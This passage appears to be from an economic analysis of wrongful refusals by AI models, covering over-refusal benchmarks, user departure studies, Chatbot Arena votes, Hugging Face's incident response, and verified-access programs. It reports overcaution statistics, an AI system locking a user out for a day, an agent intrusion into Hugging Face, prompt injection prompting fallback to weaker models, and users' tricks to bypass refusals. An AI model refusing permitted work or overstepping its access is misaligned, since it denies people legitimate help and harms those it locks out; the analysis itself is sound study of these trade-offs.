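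Kim and Kim's change would raise this illustrative score by at least 8 points. In a million requests, 100 of them harmful, it would prevent 3,200 wrongful refusals, worth $128,000, and allow at most 4 more harmful answers, costing $80,000. But if each harmful answer cost $200,000, those 4 answers would do $800,000 of harm, and the change would leave people worse off while still raising the score.

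Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their makers' services, so its results can include refusals by separate classifiers. It runs open-weight models without such classifiers. This is a sensible way to measure what an attacker can get, since an attacker could run the models the same way, but it may understate how often ordinary users are refused when a company adds its own filters to an open-weight model.

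### Refusals in dual-use biology

The index covers only harms that have no legitimate use, so a model could score well and still refuse most dual-use research. Weidener and colleagues studied this kind of research with 141 prompts about designing proteins. They wrote the prompts in groups of three, with the same task but a different target in each prompt. In one group, the user wants a protein that binds tightly to a human protein, a protein from tuberculosis bacteria or a bacterial toxin, depending on the prompt.

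Nineteen models from May 2026 refused anywhere from less than 1% to about 95% of these ordinary research prompts. Kimi K2.6 had the highest rate and Grok 4.20 ranked seventh, but both refused every attempt on a separate set of 15 clearly harmful prompts, each tried five times. Models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Meta refused few or none of the research prompts, but they also refused only 1 of 75 attempts with the harmful ones.

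Weidener and colleagues measured how well models separate safe from risky work by subtracting each model's refusal rate on benign prompts from its refusal rate on dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use requests, so it was probably refusing more benign ones, which fits its users' complaints about a surge in false positives.

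The score has a serious weakness as a measure of over-refusal, because it counts refusing a dual-use prompt as a success even though the request may be harmless. For example, a protein that binds tightly to a toxin could lead to a treatment for poisoning, so refusing a legitimate researcher would be a false positive.

### Why a refusal rate is not a cost

Test prompts aren't a sample of real requests, and a test counts every refusal equally. Suppose a test has 500 harmless trivia questions about poisons and crimes, and 500 harmless clinical questions about drug overdoses. Model A refuses 10% of the trivia questions and none of the clinical ones. Model B does the reverse, so both have an over-refusal rate of 5%.

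Suppose a million real requests include 50,000 of these trivia questions and 2,000 of these clinical ones. Refusing a trivia question costs the user $1 of time spent looking up the answer. Refusing a clinical question costs $200 on average, because a nurse has to stop and find a pharmacist, and sometimes a patient waits.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal rate on the test | 5% | 5% |
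| Harmless requests refused in real use | 5,000 | 200 |
| Users' losses | $5,000 | $40,000 |

Model A refuses 25 times as many real requests as model B but causes one-eighth of the losses. A provider that counted refusals in its own traffic would also choose the wrong model, because more accurate counts would favor model B.

Al Hasan and Biswas also found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts in a test about social groups, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. The related Llama 3 8B refused to answer a user who had written only that they were proud to be Jewish. Such a refusal may cause almost no practical loss, but it is insulting, and a measure based only on lost time would not include the insult.

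Refusals also do more damage when a model is carrying out a long task. In a conversation, a user can rephrase the question or move on. Weidener and colleagues point out that in an automated protein-design workflow, a refusal at any step stops the whole process. If a model has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing at each of ten steps, and the chances are independent, it will fail to finish about 40% of the time. At 1%, it would fail about 10% of the time, so a difference of four percentage points on a test of single prompts becomes a difference of about 30 points in finished tasks.

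## What refused users lose and whether they switch

How much a refused user loses depends on what they do next. Their next action is also one of the few signs a provider could have that the refusal was wrong.

### Four kinds of loss

Refused users most obviously lose time, which they spend rewording the question, explaining why they are asking, or trying again. If a user's time is worth $60 an hour, five minutes of this costs them $5. The provider may lose nothing. If it charges by usage, it can earn more from a user who needs three attempts than from one who gets an answer at once.

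A user may also settle for a worse answer without realizing it. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models to sensitive questions, asked from 12 locations and in 13 languages. Moderation varied with the user's location and language, and moderated answers were about half as long as unmoderated ones. Someone who sees only the shorter answer can't compare it with a longer one and may assume it is all the model can provide.

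When a refusal leaves work undone, much of the loss can fall on people other than the user. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* reports that models refused 34% of requests for politically critical material about countries that restrict such speech, compared with 14% for countries that don't. If an activist gives up on a leaflet after a refusal, its intended readers never get to read it and never know that an AI model was involved.

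Finally, refusals can lead people to stop asking many questions the chatbot would have answered. A nurse whose chatbot refuses two questions about overdoses may stop using it for any question about medicines. This loss can continue after the provider fixes the filter, because she has no reason to check for a fix.

Most refusals probably cost the user little. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) uses a survey-based estimate that the average American user got $98 of value a month from language models in 2024. For someone who sends ten requests a day, that is about 33 cents a request. The $40 loss in the earlier examples is therefore far too high for casual questions, though it may be too low for a laboratory or a company under attack. Users and the people who depend on them bear nearly all of the loss unless the user takes business away from the provider.

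### What people do after a refusal

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this as a natural experiment. In the logs of one GPT-4 version, for example, an identically worded request for an invented episode based on the film *Encanto* appears ten times, and the model refused it nine times and answered it once. Kireyev compared conversations that began with very similar prompts, adjusted for the remaining differences, and estimated how often a refusal stopped the user from sending another message.

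The data came from two public collections of conversations with 15 models between 2023 and 2025. Thirteen samples were large enough for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

Most users stop after one answer anyway, so these drops are large relative to the number who would have continued. For the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, Kireyev's figures imply that about 31 of every 100 refused users would have continued if they had received an answer, but only 21 did. Across the seven samples, refusals cut the number who continued by a quarter to a half.

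By the same figures, about 69 of the 79 users who left after a refusal would have left anyway, so a provider learns little from its logs. Comparing refused users with answered ones can also greatly overstate the effect of refusal, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model does. For a model called Koala, the raw gap was 21 points, but it shrank to 3 after adjustment, and even that could have been chance.

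Users who stayed weren't necessarily content. Among those who wrote something after a refusal, 58% retried or reworded the request, and another 20% tried tricks to get around the refusal. In one GPT-3.5 sample, 41% of the messages that followed a refusal were blank. Sending a blank message made the model try again, and it often answered the request it had just refused. A provider that measured success by conversation length would count all these messages as engagement.

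Kireyev studied only prompts that a moderation system had scored as at least slightly risky, so some of the users who left wanted something harmful, and a provider might prefer to lose them. Both collections came from free sites that attract enthusiasts and testers, and ending a conversation there is very different from cancelling a subscription.

Like the method for studying bail decisions, this method works only when a model sometimes answers prompts it usually refuses. One version of Llama 2 refused 68% of risky prompts, and its refusals were too predictable to allow a precise estimate.

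### Votes in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a free website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single prompt. He trained a classifier to identify refusals on ethical or safety grounds, refusals because the model lacked the ability or information to answer, and answers that came with a warning.

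| Type of response | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Refusal for lack of ability or information | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Users disliked ethical refusals even more than admissions that the model couldn't do the task. Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal can feel like a judgment on the person asking. Refusals did better when they were longer or engaged with the request. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a separate study of 480 people, found that the wording of a refusal affected people's reactions far more than their reason for asking did. A provider can therefore make a refusal less annoying by rewording it, but a biologist who needed the answer still doesn't have it.

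OpenAI's moderation system did not flag about 70% of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds. Many of these were jokes or questions about cheating in video games. This suggests a lot of over-refusal, although the system covers only certain kinds of harm and could have missed some dangerous requests.

Votes don't reliably show which refusals were wrong. Refusals won 11% of the time on flagged prompts and 7% on unflagged ones, so users rarely preferred a refusal even when the prompt was flagged. The voter is the person who wanted the answer, and people whom a harmful answer might hurt don't get a vote, so a company that set its threshold to win more votes would refuse too little.

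Even so, providers can see the effect of refusals in Arena results, which they can't do with sales figures. After adjusting for other differences, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered a model's chance of winning by about 37 percentage points. At that rate, refusing 3% of prompts would lower a model's overall win rate by about one point, and refusing 10% would lower it by almost four. Companies advertise their Arena rankings, so they have some reason to care about these losses.

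### Strictness and market share

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena votes to study how refusals affect competition. They estimated a discrete choice model, which infers from people's choices how much they value each feature of the options. In their model, users decide whether to make a risky request and choose the language model that gives the best response, allowing for the chance that it refuses.

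Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but they refused more often, so weaker open models could compete for risky requests. Kireyev and Vitorino conclude that making every model follow the same moderation policy could increase market concentration in favor of the proprietary models.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a proprietary model's answer to a risky request is worth 10 points to the user and an open model's is worth 7. Each user picks the model with the higher expected value, which is the value of an answer multiplied by the chance of getting one.

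| Refusal rates on risky requests | Proprietary model | Open model | Users choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary 40%, open 5% | 6.0 | 6.65 | Open |
| Both 40% | 6.0 | 4.2 | Proprietary |
| Both 5% | 9.5 | 6.65 | Proprietary |

If a tenth of all requests are risky and the proprietary model handles all the others, its share rises from 90% to 100% under either uniform rule. A strict rule leaves people with risky requests worse off than before, while a lenient one gives them better answers but may lead to more harm. Concentration alone therefore doesn't show whether a rule is good for users. Kireyev and Vitorino describe the best available policies as a frontier, along which a regulator can reduce concentration only by giving up some safety.

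For anyone the proprietary model refuses, the open model acts like a fallback, except that the first provider loses the business.

The niche for open models that refuse less hasn't stopped the market from concentrating so far. Fideres, an economics consultancy, reports that the combined usage share of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rose from about 85% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. The share might have risen faster if every model had refused the same requests, but the advantage open models gain from refusing less is evidently small compared with whatever else draws people to those three.

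### From votes to paying customers

Voting in the Arena takes almost no effort because both answers are already on the screen. A paying customer who gets a refusal has to open another product to see an alternative, and perhaps explain the whole task again. Caoui lists other differences. The Arena shows no prices, has no switching costs, and leaves out advantages such as Gemini's integration into Gmail. Its users are more technical than the public, and about 21% of their prompts concern mathematics or programming, a much larger share than on ChatGPT.

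The Arena also counts each prompt separately, while a subscriber chooses a model for months at a time. Suppose a subscriber makes 300 requests a month and the model wrongly refuses three. The model would lose those three comparisons in the Arena but could still be by far the best subscription. If those three requests were the only ones that mattered to the subscriber that month, they might leave, but the Arena would give the three the same weight as any others.

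Evidence from businesses suggests that providers rarely lose a customer when they lose a vote. Caoui cites research by Demirer and colleagues, who found that most firms send the vast majority of their requests to a single model. He also cites Nagle and Yue, who studied OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models through one account. Switching there is easy, yet users kept choosing closed models even when open ones were cheaper and performed better. An occasional refusal is therefore unlikely to make those customers switch.

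Arena votes are good evidence that people dislike refusals and will choose an answer when one is available. But they can't show how many customers or how much revenue a provider loses through refusals, and the provider would need to know this to estimate *a*, its own share of the loss.

### Hugging Face's investigation

In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines. The agents then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

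Hugging Face wanted to use its own AI agents to reconstruct the attack from the attackers' log, which contained more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. With AI, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

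Hugging Face didn't name the commercial models at first. Fortune (2026) reported on July 29 that a later account identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". The refusals were probably false positives even by Anthropic's narrower definition, because its list of permitted security work, published at the start of July, included responding to attacks. Sending Fable's blocked requests to Opus would have helped little, since Opus was refusing much of the same work.

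Switching to a local model also kept attacker data and stolen credentials within Hugging Face's own systems, so the company might have preferred one even if the commercial models had not refused its requests. It advised other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack. It also wrote that it was giving the providers feedback and that it did not consider the episode an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

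Hugging Face's loss seems to have been modest. It had the computers and expertise to run a large model, and its disclosure doesn't mention any delay from switching. A hospital or small business without those resources might have gone back to reading the log by hand, which would have taken days while the attacker could still have been in its systems. The same refusal would have done far more harm there, and few people would have heard about it.

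### Do refusals hurt defenders more than attackers?

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, argues that refusals slow defenders but not attackers. It calls the time defenders lose a "safety penalty" and says attackers avoid it because they can choose an open model with few restrictions or remove the safety training from one. Defenders often depend on a commercial model whose filters misclassify their work as an attack. During a live incident, an analyst has to go back to working by hand after each refusal. Cisco Talos adds that open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning ability that once made the penalty worth accepting.

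Its main example, the Hugging Face intrusion, shows that safeguards can obstruct a defender, but not that criminals can get equally good help elsewhere. The attacker was not a criminal using an open model. OpenAI's own models carried out the intrusion during a test for which, by Cisco Talos's account, OpenAI had deliberately removed the guardrails. Cisco Talos also says that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response, but Hugging Face didn't report a delay in its own disclosure.

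Safeguards also hinder attackers as long as closed models are ahead. An attacker who can't use the best model has to use a weaker one, which fails more often. If an attack needed five steps in a row, each as hard as Anthropic's Firefox test, and allowed no retries, Fable 5.1 without safeguards would complete it about 90% of the time and Opus 5 about 4%, based on their success rates of 98% and 52% on that test. Real attackers can retry, so using the weaker model would mostly take them more time and money and make them easier to notice.

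Cisco Talos says that running a powerful model privately is hard because suitable chips are scarce and expensive and the work takes specialized staff. Attackers face the same obstacles. Talos also reports that state-sponsored groups banned by providers moved to self-hosted models. The bans took away the models these groups had preferred, though Talos presents the move as a sign of how easily attackers escape restrictions.

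The disagreement is about whether defenders or attackers can switch more easily. The fallback formula also works when the weaker model belongs to another company. With the invented costs of $40 and $20,000, suppose defenders still lose half of what they would have lost with no alternative (f = 0.5), but blocking attackers prevents only a tenth of the harm (g = 0.1). The right threshold then rises from 0.2% to about 1%, so the provider should refuse less. If the two figures are swapped, the threshold falls to 0.04%.

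Neither side has measured f or g, and both probably vary by task. A routine phishing email doesn't require a frontier model, so blocking it prevents very little. The best closed model may be far ahead at finding new flaws in well-tested software. Even a few months' lead is useful if defenders use it to find and fix flaws before attackers get a comparable model. But defenders can do that only if the provider's safeguards let them use the better model, so wrongly refusing them wastes part of the time the safeguards gain.

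### When switching teaches the provider something

Hugging Face was close to an ideal customer to learn from because it could compare models on the same task, knew why it had switched, and told both the providers and the public. Few refused users can attract as much publicity. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model received even more attention than the attack itself.

The risk of losing a large customer can even make a provider too reluctant to refuse. Suppose a developer who spends $2,000 a year with a provider is wrongly refused, needs $10 worth of time to set up a competing model, and never returns. The first provider loses up to $2,000 in revenue that year, but most of this moves to its competitor, much as most sales lost to false declines go to other merchants. The provider's loss is far larger than the customer's, so *a* is well above 1. If many customers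 behaved this way, providers would have reason to answer requests that they ought to refuse.

Lock-in has the opposite effect. For example, a security company might make 10,000 requests a month and have 2% of them wrongly refused. If each refusal costs it $40, it loses $8,000 a month. Moving to a competitor would cost $50,000, and the competitor's model is worth $5,000 a month less to the company in its other work. The company would gain only $3,000 a month by leaving and would need almost 17 months to recover the cost of the move. It may well stay, and the provider would then see a loyal customer. Even if moving were free, the provider could impose up to $5,000 of losses a month before the customer had any reason to leave.

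The company could instead keep its main provider and send only the refused requests elsewhere. Cisco Talos describes a gateway that detects refusals and automatically passes those prompts to a less restricted model. This greatly reduces the customer's loss, but it also weakens the signal to the provider, which loses only 200 of 10,000 requests, all of which it had chosen not to answer. The customer does now have an exact record of every refusal, which it could share if the provider asked.

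Individual users have less influence, and most pay nothing. Only about 5% of ChatGPT's users had subscriptions in 2025, according to a report that Caoui cites. Users may leave after very few bad experiences. In research on a banking chatbot cited by Kireyev, about 45% of long-term departures came after a single failed exchange, and 90% came after three or fewer. The failures may not have caused all of those departures, but so few failures give a company very little to study about each person who leaves.

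Providers may also be stricter with the users who have the least influence. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared chat websites with the services developers use to access the same companies' models. The websites moderated 18% of sensitive test statements, compared with 9% through Gemini's developer service and 13% through ChatGPT's. Developers buy more and can switch more easily, which might explain the difference. But providers could also have good reasons to treat the two differently, since chat websites also serve children and people in distress, and developers can add their own filters.

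A refused user with accounts on several chatbots can easily take a simple question to another one, much as a shopper whose card is declined can usually pay with another card within seconds. An employee whose company has approved only one model has no approved alternative. Even users who can switch may find that the other model lacks their files and earlier conversation, gives a worse answer, or also refuses.

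A cardholder also always learns that a payment has failed, but an AI user may not notice that a weaker model has answered in place of the usual one. That user may conclude that AI isn't very good at chemistry, and would then have no reason to expect a competitor to do better.

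## Ways to lower or reveal the cost of wrongful refusals

Providers already use several remedies for wrongful refusals, including partial answers, visible notices and verified access. Independent audits of refusals, public targets, error figures for each field and thresholds that customers set at their own risk are still mostly proposals.

### Partial answers

A model can answer the safe part of a request instead of refusing all of it. OpenAI calls this a safe completion and began training its models for it with GPT-5. Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to comply or refuse based on its judgment of the user's intent, while the method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) focuses on whether the model's answer is safe. The model first learns from examples of reasoning through OpenAI's written safety policies. Training then rewards it for being helpful, either directly or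 by suggesting something safer, and reduces the reward for unsafe content in proportion to its severity.

Instead of answering fully or refusing, a provider can give a partial answer. In an invented example, a wrongful refusal costs $40, a harmful answer costs $20,000, and a general explanation gives a harmless user 60% of the value of a full answer but gives an attacker enough to do only 5% of the harm.

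| Response | Loss if the request is harmless | Harm if the request is harmful | Cheapest when the chance of harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | $0 | $20,000 | Below 0.08% |
| General explanation | $16 | $1,000 | 0.08% to 2.3% |
| Refusal | $40 | $0 | Above 2.3% |

When the provider could only answer or refuse, it refused requests with more than a 0.2% chance of being harmful. With general explanations as a third option, a request with a 1% chance gets one instead of a refusal, which lowers its expected cost from about $40 to $26. But a request with a 0.1% chance, which used to get a full answer, now gets a general explanation too. Partial answers therefore give some harmless users more help than before and others less.

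OpenAI found that safe-completion training made models more helpful, improved safety on dual-use prompts and made the remaining failures less severe. It tested the method in controlled experiments and by comparing GPT-5 with the older o3. The experiments are better evidence because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. GPT-5 still refused some harmless prompts outright, and more of them than Claude 4.5 or Gemini 3 did, in the 2026 test that generated new prompts.

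Card payments have no exact counterpart to a partial answer, because a partial payment doesn't complete a purchase. The closest is the BBVA experiment, in which researchers multiplied each payment's fraud probability by its amount. OpenAI's training similarly gives more weight to severe failures than to mild ones.

A user may not notice what a partial answer leaves out, and most tests would count the response as an answer rather than a refusal. A provider could therefore report a lower refusal rate without giving users any more of what they need. Attackers could also ask for a dangerous procedure in pieces, each harmless enough to pass.

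A related method, *ALTSTEER* (2026), adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes, adding explanations and safer alternatives to its refusals without changing which requests it refuses. This could help users who have a good alternative, but a biologist who needs the original answer gets only a more pleasant refusal. The biologist may then be less likely to cancel their subscription. In that case, the provider would lose less from the refusal while the biologist would lose almost as much as before, which would give the provider a reason to refuse more.

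### Clarifying questions and visible reasons

A clarifying question works well when a request is ambiguous. Someone who asks how to get rid of a virus may have an infected computer or a cold, and asking which resolves the ambiguity. A question helps less when the provider doubts the user's intentions, because an attacker can easily lie.

Suppose a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, and 95% of honest users but only 60% of attackers can give a convincing explanation. After a convincing explanation, the chance of harm is still about 0.6%, three times the 0.2% threshold. A bank that texts a code to the cardholder's phone gets much stronger evidence. If 95% of cardholders and 5% of thieves can enter the code, a correct code cuts a 1% chance of fraud to about 0.05%.

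A chatbot's explanation of a block tells the user that a safeguard stopped the answer, so the user doesn't conclude that the model lacks the knowledge. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, shows how useful this can be. The researcher's colleague Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, wanted to know how a laboratory method breaks open human cells in a patient's sample so that the microbes' DNA is easier to read. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. In another session, its notice had explained that the model had stronger safeguards because it was more capable than earlier ones, and that these safeguards could sometimes flag work close to biology research.

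The two researchers put the same question to four leading open-weight models and the older Opus 5, and all five answered. Quick gave the best open-weight answers 85% and Opus 5's answer 75%. DeepSeek's answer took under four minutes and cost five cents, and Opus 5.5's refusal cost about half as much. One question, graded by the person who wrote it, is weak evidence of which model is best. But it does show that a user who knows about a block can take the work elsewhere, which shifts more of the loss to the provider.

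Giving reasons for a refusal also helps attackers. Suppose a request will get past a filter only if the attacker picks the right one of two options for each of ten details. If each notice named one wrong detail, the attacker could correct them one by one and would need at most about ten attempts. If the notice revealed only that a filter had blocked the request, the attacker might have to try all 1,024 combinations. Naming only the general subject, such as biology, gives an attacker almost no new information but lets an honest user know which filter to complain about. Similarly, a card decline code for suspected fraud gives the cardholder a reason without revealing which pattern looked suspicious.

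Notices don't help if the system's reaction to a suspicious request itself does damage. In *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, hadad (2026) reports that an AI system locked someone out of a company's systems for more than 24 hours, and argues that an AI should refuse by stopping and telling the user, leaving bans and reports to the provider. Otherwise, an attacker could shut down a hospital's records by planting a file that makes the staff look malicious.

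The post makes the same objection to automatic fallbacks. An attacker can hide instructions about hacking in a document that an AI agent will read. If the instructions trigger the classifier, the system may switch to a weaker model that is easier to trick. For agents that read material from strangers, stopping to ask may be better than falling back, even though the fallback would inconvenience a harmless user less.

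### Verified access

With verified access, providers rely on evidence that is harder to fake than a user's explanation. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April it added tiers for users who do more to prove they are defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The program is now called Daybreak Trusted Access. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until October, when the company divided it into three.

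| Tier | Work it is meant for | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations, and individuals on paid plans | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Organizations on enterprise or developer plans, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but now longer because of high demand |
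| Anthropic, Specialized | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organizations on the same plans, for up to 25 users | None |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, checking fixes | Adults, organizations and governments | None given |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorized testing and research on flaws | Businesses | None given |

Anthropic has shortened the wait for defenders. In October it aimed to reply to any applicant within seven business days, and it later set a two-day target for Defense Access. Two days is still too long for a company that applies after an attack has begun. The intruders at Hugging Face, for example, moved through its systems in a single weekend.

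Higher tiers of access have stricter requirements. Anthropic asks individuals for a passport or similar document and sometimes a live selfie. An organization must also give its registration number and attest that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys (the passwords that software uses) at least every seven days. For Red Team Access, it must also control its employees' devices and carry out background checks. A small testing firm without a recognized credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent proof of client work. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government.

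Members of Anthropic's program must accept data retention unless their organization already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos. The rule was stricter in April, when Anthropic's application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded every organization with zero data retention. OpenAI approves program access and zero data retention separately, so a customer who wants both has to arrange each one.

Both companies exclude some people who do legitimate work. An independent researcher can join only the lower tier at either company, even if the work involves writing exploits. OpenAI's lower tier doesn't reduce refusals on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so an individual defender who applies in the normal way can't get looser safeguards on them. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves, and OpenAI directs companies with customer-facing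 products to a separate partner program. Anthropic is also more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the capabilities on.

Biologists need a different approval, since Anthropic's cybersecurity program leaves its biology filters unchanged. In August, Anthropic was still limiting biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models while it built an access program with the US government. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now offers approved professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Vetted organizations can also use the newest version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's life sciences program considers an applicant's biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. For approved applicants, its models give more detail on dual-use questions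 but still block help with weapons. Customers apply through their OpenAI account representative, which is awkward for a small laboratory that doesn't have one.

These programs move part of the cost of refusals onto users. Suppose applying takes three hours of a user's time, valued at $60 an hour, and each wrongful refusal costs the user $40. Applying is worthwhile only if the user expects it to prevent at least five refusals. A user who expects two a year will sensibly not apply, and will lose $80 a year. If 100,000 users are in that position, they lose $8 million a year, which the program doesn't reduce or record.

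Anthropic tells customers that they don't need its verification program to patch known issues, so the engineer who wrote ./techtipsy's angry post shouldn't have needed an exemption. When Anthropic's classifier blocks that work anyway, the user has to do verification paperwork to correct the classifier's mistake.

Verifying some users can also justify treating everyone else more strictly. Suppose 1% of the people who make a certain kind of request are attackers, and that 80% of honest users but only 5% of attackers get verified. The attackers' share falls to about 0.06% among verified users, well below the 0.2% threshold, but rises to 4.6% among the rest because most honest users have left that group. This effect is small when few honest users apply and grows as more do, so a successful program disadvantages harmless users who can't or won't join it.

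The closest remedy in card payments is 3-D Secure, where the issuer usually takes on a defined liability when it authenticates a buyer. An AI provider takes on no such liability when it approves a user. OpenAI instead makes members responsible for keeping their work within the approved scope. A bank also checks individual payments, while an AI provider approves an account for many requests, so a stolen account is worth more to an attacker. This is presumably why Anthropic wants its members to replace their keys often. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect its extra checks to prevent all misuse.

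### Appeals and independent audits

Users can already appeal in a limited way. If OpenAI blocks a clearly defensive request from an approved member, it asks the member to send its support staff the exact message, the time and a short description of the task. Anthropic lets rejected applicants to its cybersecurity program reapply after seven days. These procedures may correct a mistake, but rarely in time to save the work, and they help only people who take the trouble to use them.

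Anthropic has a more developed system for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards, than for wrongful refusals. In July it proposed rating the severity of a jailbreak from 0 to 4, based on how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to find. Researchers can submit jailbreaks through a dedicated program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Anthropic gave an email address for comments on the safeguards themselves, including complaints about wrongful blocks.

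The same approach would work for wrongful refusals. Anthropic's scale gives a jailbreak no credit for revealing what any attacker could already find. A jailbreak that uncovered the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, before other tools could find it, would have scored high, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects that flaw. A scale for refusals could rate each one by how much worse the user's best alternative was, how many tasks the block affects, how urgent the work was and whether the user could tell what had happened. If DeepSeek's answer to the question about breaking open human cells is as good as Quick thought it was, refusing that question would score low, but it would also have prevented little harm because the user could get the answer elsewhere.

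An independent audit could supply the cases to score. Suppose an outside reviewer draws 400 blocked requests at random from each of ten fields and reads them without answering any. The estimated share of harmless requests in each field would be accurate to within about five percentage points. At three minutes per request, reading all 4,000 would take 200 hours and cost $20,000 at $100 an hour. The reviewer could then contact some of the users to ask what they did next and how long it took, since the text of the requests can't show this.

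This audit is a proposal, although Anthropic has done something similar internally with samples of older models' cybersecurity traffic. An outside reviewer might find more wrongful refusals than the company expects, since many merchants underestimated their own false decline rates. But like the provider's own staff, the reviewer couldn't see requests from customers with zero data retention or know the intent behind dual-use requests.

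### Targets and published figures

A provider could also give one team a target for wrongful refusals and the authority to change the classifier. Otherwise, no one is responsible for wrongful refusals, which are a side effect of other people's work to prevent harm. Anthropic must already measure false positives by category, because it uses the rates to decide which blocked requests to bill for. It would still need to set a limit on the losses from false positives and make one person responsible for staying within it.

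A badly defined target could backfire for AI teams, as with merchants' fraud teams. An AI team could improve its figures by replacing refusals with unhelpful partial answers or, under Anthropic's narrower definition of a false positive, by widening the range of requests it means to block.

A target based on losses would be harder to game than one based on counts. Suppose the audit finds that a wrongly blocked homework question costs $1 and a wrongly blocked laboratory question costs $300. A team with a limit of $100,000 a month could wrongly block 100,000 homework questions or 333 laboratory ones, so it would have a reason to look for the laboratory ones first. The dollar estimates would be rough, but counting every refusal equally assumes that they all cost the same, which is certainly wrong.

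Customers could compare providers more usefully if each one published the share of harmless requests it refuses in each field, since an average over all users hides the few whom refusals hurt most. Anthropic's published fallback figures don't give that share. Providers would also have to measure it on a shared set of test questions alongside their own traffic, because a company whose refusals had already driven biologists away would otherwise report a low refusal rate in biology.

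### Thresholds that customers set

Google already lets developers loosen some of its filters. The proposal would let customers choose the refusal threshold, but would also make them liable for any additional harm. A customer that loses money from both wrongful refusals and harmful responses has a reason to weigh one against the other, as do the European merchants that Visa allows to authenticate their own buyers.

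Suppose a company runs a game in which players talk to AI characters. A wrongful refusal spoils a scene and costs the company $0.50 in lost spending, while an abusive answer costs it $50 in refunds and complaints. The model should therefore refuse when the chance of an abusive answer is above about 1%. A company that makes a reading app for children might lose $5,000 from the same abusive answer, which lowers the threshold to 0.01% if a wrongful refusal also costs it $0.50. No single setting suits both companies, and each knows its own losses better than the provider does.

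The arrangement fails when the harm exceeds what the customer could pay, because the customer then has the same reason to be too lenient as a provider with too few assets. It also fails if nobody can trace the harm to the customer. The provider could require insurance, but an insurer would have the same trouble with untraceable harm.

Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction. A security firm that wants to use Anthropic's looser safeguards in client work must name a company officer to sign off on the service. In a managed service, clients receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. The officer's signature makes it easier to hold someone responsible, though Anthropic still chooses the refusal threshold.

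### Where the card comparison fails

The card industry could put a dollar figure on its errors because of how card fraud works. A bank that wrongly approves 1,000 payments of $100 loses at most $100,000, plus fees. Most victims notice, and the bank soon learns from their chargebacks which payments were fraudulent. The cardholder, the merchant and both banks also have contracts that settle who pays.

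Harm from an AI model's answer may have none of these properties. Suppose that answering a certain kind of biology question has a one in a million chance of leading to $10 billion of harm. After 100,000 answers, there would be a 90% chance that none had led to harm, and the provider might conclude that the questions were safe, even though the expected harm was $1 billion. The victims would be strangers who had never agreed to the provider's terms, and if the attacker kept quiet, people might never learn that a model had helped.

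A bank can therefore learn from experience how much caution it needs, but experience can mislead an AI provider on the subjects where caution matters most. Remedies that depend on observing harm work only where harm is limited and somebody will report it. Other remedies need only evidence that a request was harmless, which a provider can get from its wording or from the user.

| Remedy | Insults, lock picking, everyday health | Security work with both uses | Research that could lead to a catastrophe |
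|---|---|---|---|
| Partial answers | Useful | Useful if the principle helps defenders without the exploit | Risky, because attackers can combine the pieces |
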